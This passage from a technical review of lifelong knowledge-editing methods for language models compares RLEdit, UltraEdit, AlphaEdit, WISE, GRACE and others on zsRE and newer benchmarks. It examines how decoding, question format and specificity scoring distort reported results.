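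*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) presents RLEdit, a hypernetwork editor. An ordinary hypernetwork stays fixed while the model it edits keeps changing, so its predictions become steadily less suitable. RLEdit treats hypernetwork training as a reinforcement-learning problem over a sequence of edits.

UltraEdit needs no training. For each fact, it records the hidden state $h$ at the answer's position and the gradient there, and standardises both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. If $\tilde h_i$ and $\tilde g_i$ are the standardised versions, the change for a batch is

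$$\Delta=(H^\top H+I)^{-1}H^\top V,\qquad v_i=-\eta\,\lVert\tilde h_i\rVert^2\,\tilde g_i$$

where the rows of $H$ are the original hidden states, the rows of $V$ are the vectors $v_i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edits.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these methods on 20,000 zsRE edits. The edits were made in batches of 100, except with WISE, which takes one fact at a time. Ma and colleagues used the same set-up for StableEdit, a refinement of UltraEdit, and also scored the unedited models. The table combines both sets of results. The first three columns of scores are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

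| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Efficacy, GPT-J | Efficacy, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.76 | 35.83 | 38.93 | 27.22 | 44.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.24 | 10.97 | 9.06 | 15.11 | 13.69 |
| WISE | 40.94 | 40.27 | 37.40 | 34.13 | 34.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.34 | 67.85 | 22.94 | 50.23 | 0.00 |
| RLEdit | 91.34 | 89.68 | 41.94 | 73.34 | 72.57 |
| UltraEdit | 90.07 | 87.36 | 49.51 | 78.03 | 85.30 |
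| StableEdit | 90.61 | 88.38 | 48.23 | 82.12 | 87.39 |
| UltraEdit, 100,000 edits | 87.80 | 85.48 | 46.74 | 72.95 | 81.13 |

On Llama, WISE's 40.94 is only four points above the unedited model's score, and on Mistral WISE scores ten points below the unedited model. UltraEdit and StableEdit clearly work on all three models. On Llama, RLEdit has the best efficacy and paraphrase scores and UltraEdit has the best specificity, so the choice between them depends on which of these measures matters more.

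UltraEdit lost only two or three points on Llama when the number of edits rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Gu and colleagues did not run the older methods on 100,000 edits because of the time it would take. Ma and colleagues measured 6.02 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit and 0.07 for UltraEdit. At those rates, 20,000 edits would take about 33 hours with AlphaEdit and about 23 minutes with UltraEdit.

UltraEdit seems to depend on its running statistics. Without the normalisation, its average efficacy over the three models fell from 84.47 to 36.15, which is also the average for the unedited models. The paraphrase and specificity scores were almost as close to the unedited averages. The edits had therefore had almost no effect and had not broken the models, probably because raw gradients are too small to produce a noticeable change. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a drastic drop, and Ma and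 colleagues describe similar results as a collapse. Freezing the statistics after the start was far more harmful, and brought efficacy down to 1.11.

Ma and colleagues also found that early edits can help later ones. Edits in the second half of a run worked better when the run included the first half than when it skipped it. Their explanation is that the early edits give the method a better estimate of what a typical gradient looks like. StableEdit therefore starts with a few warm-up edits.

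### Damage that zsRE scores miss

A model can still give most of its new answers after losing much of its general ability. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Gu and colleagues gave Llama-3 four other tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. AlphaEdit significantly lowered performance on all four, although its zsRE efficacy was still 74.34. RLEdit noticeably lowered performance on one test, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Performance was fairly stable with WISE and stayed close to the unedited model's with UltraEdit.

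In other experiments, older methods failed after a few thousand edits. Liu and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, and MEMIT's scores fell to almost zero on several tasks, while AlphaEdit kept much higher scores. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports a run of 20,877 CounterFact edits in which earlier methods, including AlphaEdit, typically dropped to near zero on language-understanding tasks within 4,000 edits. Ma and colleagues made 30,000 edits to Llama-3 and found that RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit largely kept their scores on such tasks.

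### When the model writes the answer itself

Most of these scores probably come from teacher forcing, although Gu and colleagues call their measure "Exact Match", which suggests something stricter. Ma and colleagues report identical UltraEdit scores, and their unedited GPT-J scores 27.22, close to the 26.4 in the MEMIT experiments. A model that had to produce whole answers unaided would probably have scored much lower.

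Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made autoregressive decoding, where the model writes the answer from its own earlier tokens, one of their main measures. Yang and colleagues had argued for it in 2025. Jung and colleagues inserted 743 zsRE facts one at a time into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them all at the end. These are their results in per cent:

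| Method | Efficacy, teacher forcing | Efficacy, autoregressive | Paraphrase, teacher forcing | Paraphrase, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 37.8 | 2.1 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
| WISE | 37.9 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 5.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.2 | 53.8 | 82.0 | 45.1 |
| GLIME | 91.5 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 59.8 |

GRACE and WISE seem to succeed on more than a third of the facts under teacher forcing. But unedited Llama-3, a close relative of this model, scores about 37 on the same kind of test, so most of their apparent success probably doesn't come from the edits. It also nearly disappears when the model has to write the answer. GRACE is unusual in doing no damage. After a run of edits from another dataset, MQuAKE, the edited model matched the unedited one exactly on five tests of general ability.

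GLIME, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, trains simultaneously on the new fact, a few earlier edits, and pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated prompts. The pairs are meant to keep the model's ordinary writing intact. GLIME also removes the part of each gradient that points in directions important to earlier edits, much as O-Edit does. Its specificity was lower than AlphaEdit's, at 13.3 against 18.7 under autoregressive decoding.

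The decoding method can change the ranking of editing methods. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit led GLIME by 98.4 to 94.8 in teacher-forced efficacy, but GLIME led by 41.7 to 35.4 with autoregressive decoding.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

AlphaEdit appears in so many experiments that its efficacy on zsRE shows how much depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | Model | Edits | Batch size | Scoring | Efficacy |
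|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 100 | probably teacher forcing | 94.27 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | 100 | probably teacher forcing | 86.10 |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | 100 | probably teacher forcing | 74.34 |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 743 | 1 | teacher forcing | 88.2 |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 743 | 1 | autoregressive | 53.8 |

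Ma's and Gu's results differ by almost 12 points, even though the model, number of edits and batch size are the same. StableEdit and UltraEdit differ by only about half a point on Llama-3. A lead that small is weak evidence that one method is better unless the same team ran both, and perhaps even then.

For a given number of edits, batch size determines how often the weights change. AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply after about 3,000 edits in a longer zsRE run by Jung and colleagues, but kept working through 20,000 edits elsewhere. Those 20,000 edits were made in batches of 100, which takes only 200 updates, compared with 3,000 updates for 3,000 single edits. For this reason, *HiEdit* (2026) uses 8,000 single edits instead of the 400 batches of 20 or 80 batches of 100 used in earlier work. RLEdit's efficacy there was 81.43, about ten points lower than in Gu's much longer run, on a model with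 almost the same unedited score as Llama-3. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses both designs, with 4,000 single edits and 100 batches of 100.

Short runs in large batches are also becoming too easy. In Liu's experiments with 2,000 edits on GPT-J, Liu's own method scored 99.82 on efficacy and AlphaEdit scored 99.56.

### Larger datasets beside zsRE

zsRE is becoming too small for the largest editing experiments, which is one reason to use other datasets. It has about 152,000 facts, and UltraEdit has already been tested with 100,000 edits. Ma and colleagues used WikiBigEdit, a newer dataset, for runs of 500,000 edits. On Llama-3, StableEdit had an efficacy of 72.44 and UltraEdit 68.99, a clearer difference than on zsRE.

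Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench, which has over two million records. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the questions. Each record has the same three parts as a zsRE record, and the question used for the edit always names its subject, because methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit need to locate it. They checked only random samples for quality.

Tests on the newer datasets also show weaknesses that tests on zsRE miss. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 74.34 on zsRE but 4.51 on UltraEditBench. WikiBigEdit includes questions that require the model to combine facts. After 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3, UltraEdit scored 79.60 for efficacy but only 35.64 on these questions, while AlphaEdit scored 63.24 and 0.01, respectively.

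Specificity scores on UltraEditBench need particular caution. Unedited Llama-3 scores 27.24, but it scores 78.05 after two million UltraEdit edits. The score could not rise this much if the edits left unrelated answers unchanged. Perhaps the edits teach the model the expected answer format, or perhaps some of the "unrelated" facts are among the two million edited ones.

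## Experiments that test the benchmark itself

A zsRE score depends on the editing method, how the model produces its answer, how the questions are worded, and which unrelated question is paired with each edit. Several teams have changed the last three while keeping the editing methods the same. If a score collapses after such a change, much of the original score came from the test's setup.

### Letting the model finish its own answer

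Most zsRE scores come from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of each answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this usual scoring with something closer to real use. They made single edits with six methods on three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their realistic scoring differs in four ways:

| | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
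|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | A short instruction, then the question |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | The model builds on its own earlier tokens |
| End of the answer | At the length of the target | Where the model stops |
| Marking | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

Average efficacy on 10,000 zsRE records fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. On QAEdit, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built from three question-answering collections, it fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The scoring therefore matters far more than the choice between these two datasets. These are the zsRE results by method, in per cent, with the usual score first and the realistic score second:

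| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 44.1 | 100.0 → 70.6 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 97.7 → 71.9 | not tested |
| ROME (corrected version) | 96.4 → 74.1 | 75.7 → 60.8 | 99.6 → 82.0 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 86.8 → 70.7 | 98.2 → 80.3 |
| GRACE | 98.6 → 3.3 | 99.5 → 3.5 | 99.9 → 3.6 |
| WISE | 99.9 → 13.9 | 94.8 → 3.3 | 85.9 → 9.1 |

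GRACE and WISE, which keep their edits outside the original weights, fail almost completely under realistic scoring. Without them, the average is still about 64%. The ranking also changes. On Llama-2, ROME is among the lowest under the usual scoring but the highest under realistic scoring.

Because four things changed at once, the drop is not all due to teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues separated the causes on Llama-3 with 3,000 QAEdit records (they did not repeat this part on zsRE). Each column below adds one change to the column before it:

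| Method | Usual scoring | + instruction | + own tokens | + judge | + natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, scores drop most when the model generates until it stops on its own. GRACE loses most of its score when an instruction precedes the question. The drop from switching from teacher forcing to autoregressive decoding also depends on the prompt. When the prompt was the question alone, the switch lowered ROME's score by less than two points.

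When an edited model fails to stop after the correct answer, the edit may still have worked. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. The judge's instructions are to mark repeated answers as incorrect. The repetition would annoy a user, but the model has evidently stored the fact. The edit probably trained it to produce the name but didn't train it to stop afterwards. Other continuations are worse. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model gave the expected answer, "April 1st", but then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

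*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) used a more lenient rule, which let the model write 20 tokens and counted the answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in them. With 16 edits per batch on GPT-J, MEMIT's zsRE score fell only from 72.7% to 62.9% under this rule. Unedited GPT-J fell from 27.8% to 6.6%, so MEMIT's lead over it grew. These scores appear to pool the edited, reworded and unrelated questions, which would explain why MEMIT starts so low. If so, much of its ten-point drop may come from unrelated questions that GPT-J could never answer.

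Scoring by string match can give a model credit for an accidental match. In one case from another dataset, the expected answer was "Rome", and the model got credit for mentioning a politician's birthplace. Such matches should be rare on zsRE, where models reached their final accuracy within a few tokens.

Under realistic scoring, sequential editing performs much worse than single edits. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, average efficacy was about 8% after 1,000 zsRE edits made one at a time. ROME, MEMIT and MEND also scored very low under the usual scoring, so the choice of scoring made little difference for them. But fine-tuning on Llama-3 fell from 87.9% under the usual scoring to 1.3% under realistic scoring, and WISE on Mistral fell from 74.2% to 1.7%. The comparison leaves out later editors such as AlphaEdit, which still scored above 50% with autoregressive decoding in the shorter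 run by Jung and colleagues.

### Asking for the same fact in another form

The reworded prompt in a zsRE record is also a question. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL with zsRE questions, then gave the model a sentence to complete with the same fact. About 70% of the edits that had worked on the question failed on the sentence. One edit set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with April 15, 1869. After another edit, the model answered "Harvard University" when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but wrote "Oxford University" when it completed a sentence about him.

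Gupta and colleagues concluded that zsRE doesn't separate changing a fact from teaching a model to answer questions. GPT-2 XL is a base model, trained to continue text. An edit in question form may teach it to complete a particular string of words with "1904" but have little effect on what it writes about Martha Neumark elsewhere.

If base models fail because they don't treat questions as requests for facts, zsRE may still be suitable for models that do. It is therefore reasonable to limit the 70% figure to base models, but the problem still affects the older results, since the main zsRE experiments with ROME and MEMIT used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both base models. A better objection is that the experiment runs in only one direction. Editing with a sentence and then asking a question would show how much of the failure is due to ROME and how much to the question format.

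Instruction-tuned models have trained on questions and requests, so they should be better subjects. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four datasets. It tried two changes of form other than the switch from question to sentence. The main example, from CounterFact, changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After the edit, the model correctly completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Even when the researchers inserted the sentence that her mother language is not English, the edited model tended to give English as her mother language.

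Their explanation is that these methods tie the subject's name to the new answer and largely ignore the words in between. The negation test alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that overlooks the word "not" would fail it without any edit. The other test, in which the model judges whether the new statement is true or false, is more convincing, because every method scored much lower on it than on the ordinary prompt. So instruction tuning does not guarantee that an edit carries over to other forms of the question, although the gap between zsRE questions and ordinary sentences could still be far from 70%.

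### Choosing and scoring the unrelated question

The 2022 ROME paper described zsRE's specificity score as insensitive. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered it only from 24.2 to 23.2, while the corresponding score on CounterFact fell from 78.1 to 40.4.

CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements, and its specificity check uses subjects close to the edited one. For the edit about Danielle Darrieux, one such subject could be another person whose mother tongue is French. The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English" for that person. A score of 40.4 therefore means that the fine-tuned model usually gave the new, wrong answer a higher probability for subjects that the edit should not have affected.

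The two scores are not comparable because the zsRE score of 24.2 is the average credit for the tokens of a correct answer, while the CounterFact score of 78.1 is the share of two-way comparisons that the model gets right. In relative terms, fine-tuning lowered the zsRE score by 4% and the CounterFact score by 48%. But the tests differ in both the choice of questions and the scoring, and either could explain the gap between these drops.

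*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, a study from January 2026, kept zsRE's unrelated questions and changed only the scoring. It first tested unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these questions. GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, found that the model's response agreed with the dataset's answer in only 33% of cases. The model's token score was 40.6 on those questions and 37.6 on the other 67%. The score is supposed to show whether knowledge has survived an edit, but it barely depends on whether the model had the knowledge to begin with. One reason is that it gives credit for predictable words within an answer.

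The study's alternative compares the edited model with the unedited one and needs no correct answer. It takes the $k$ most likely next tokens after the question, before and after the edit, and measures how many they have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of questions after which the most likely next token is unchanged. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 zsRE edits in a single batch:

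| Method | Efficacy | Specificity, token score | Same first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 40.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.65 |

PMET has a higher token score than MEMIT, and both score higher than the unedited model. But PMET changed the first token of the response to most of the unrelated questions. RLEdit changed it for nearly all of them, while its token score fell by only two points.

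The researchers also lowered the constant that controls how strongly MEMIT protects existing knowledge, from 1.5 million to 150. As expected, the share of unchanged first tokens fell, from 82.6% to 29.4%, but the token score stayed between 39.4 and 43.4.

However, a model's first token can change without the model losing the fact. zsRE edits teach a model to answer questions with only a name or date, so an answer that used to begin with "The" may now begin with the name. Two of the study's results suggest that this happens. Exact matches with the dataset's answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2% after editing with MEMIT's usual setting. On CounterFact, where the prompts are unfinished sentences, 76.8% of first tokens stayed the same under that setting, compared with 43.6% on zsRE. The new measure therefore probably overstates the damage that the old one misses.

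Yang and colleagues also used unrelated zsRE questions to find damage that the usual scoring understates. After a single fine-tuning edit to Llama-3, specificity was 95.3% under the usual scoring and 59.7% under realistic scoring. The random questions are therefore more useful than the token score's low sensitivity suggests.

### A lookup table as a rival

A cache of stored answers scored almost perfectly on standard zsRE, but MEND clearly beat it on a harder version that Mitchell and colleagues called zsRE-hard.

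The best guide to what makes such a test harder is a dataset that much the same team built a few months later. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced the editing method SERAC and tested it on QA-hard, which may or may not be the same set as zsRE-hard. QA-hard keeps the zsRE edits and adds three kinds of question:

- Implied facts. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", the test may ask where Boris Johnson is prime minister.
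- True-or-false questions, such as whether Theresa May is the UK prime minister.
- Unrelated questions that resemble the edited one. An edit about the type of the ship USS Lawrence comes with a question about the type of USS Sumner.

A cache can return only the stored answer or nothing, so when the edit is "Boris Johnson" and the right response is "the UK" or "false", it fails even if it matches the question to the edit. SERAC also stores its edits, but it uses a classifier to decide whether a question is within the scope of an edit, and a small second model to generate the response from that edit. The results below are for ten edits at once on a T5 model. Drawdown here is the share of unrelated answers that changed.

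| Method | Edit success, zsRE | Edit success, QA-hard | Drawdown, zsRE | Drawdown, QA-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.321 | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| Cache | 0.944 | 0.515 | 0.051 | 0.132 |
| MEND | 0.823 | 0.478 | 0.187 | 0.255 |
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.913 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The cache clearly lost to MEND on zsRE-hard but beat it on QA-hard. Either the two sets differ, or making ten edits at once hurt MEND's performance. In both experiments, the cache lost its near-perfect score once the test required more than handling rewordings.

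In the fine-tuning row, drawdown doubled when similar questions replaced random ones, even though both columns define drawdown the same way. This helps answer the question that the CounterFact comparison left open, because it shows that the choice of unrelated questions matters as well as the scoring.

SERAC's success on QA-hard partly reflects its training, which included automatically generated implied facts and true-or-false questions. A method can therefore do well on a harder test by learning its format. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SERAC got every question wrong when 512 CounterFact edits were turned into questions beginning "Is it true that". Asked whether it is true that Boris Johnson is the prime minister, it would still reply "Boris Johnson". The paper attributes the failures to a second model that was too small and had overfitted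 to its training questions.

A simple cache is enough if it gives the right answer to rewordings of a known question and the operator needs nothing more. But a cache doesn't automatically recognise rewordings. In the single-edit experiments by Yang and colleagues, GRACE, a more elaborate cache, had a paraphrase score of only 26% to 35% on zsRE, even under teacher forcing.

### Facts that needed no edit, and facts that follow from one

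Testing whether an edit corrects a model's mistake requires a question the model gets wrong. HalluEditBench, a benchmark made of questions that models demonstrably get wrong, reports that models answered 37.49% of zsRE items correctly before any edit.

That percentage is probably too high, because it is very close to the 38.1% that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets under token scoring, which gives credit for predictable parts of wrong answers. When Pohl and colleagues had unedited models write their answers, GPT-J's score fell from 27.8% to 6.6% and GPT-2 XL's from 23.9% to 4.9%. Undeserved credit therefore inflates these older models' scores more than prior knowledge does. Larger and newer models presumably know more of the answers.

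The obvious remedy is to ask the model each question first and edit only the answers it gets wrong. Yang and colleagues did this for QAEdit, leaving 12,715 of its 19,249 questions for Llama-2 and 10,467 for Llama-3, but they used zsRE unfiltered. CounterFact avoids the problem by inserting false answers, which a model is unlikely to give already. But this means it tests edits that an operator correcting a model would not make.

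A real correction should also change whatever follows from it. If a model learns that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, it should name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. Yao and colleagues tested this ability, which they called portability, in 2023. QA-hard tests edits from zsRE itself, though it mixes questions about implied facts with true-or-false questions and ordinary rewordings. On QA-hard, MEND's edit success fell from 0.823 to 0.478.

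Pohl and colleagues ran the same editors on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require the model to combine an edited fact with others. When GPT-J had to write its answers, MEMIT scored 62.9% on zsRE and 15.3% on MQuAKE. An editor that put the new facts into the prompt scored 65.6% and 19.8%, so GPT-J mostly failed to draw the conclusion even when given the new facts. Low scores on implied facts therefore reflect the model's reasoning as well as the quality of the edit, and a fair test needs to include the prompt-based result for comparison.
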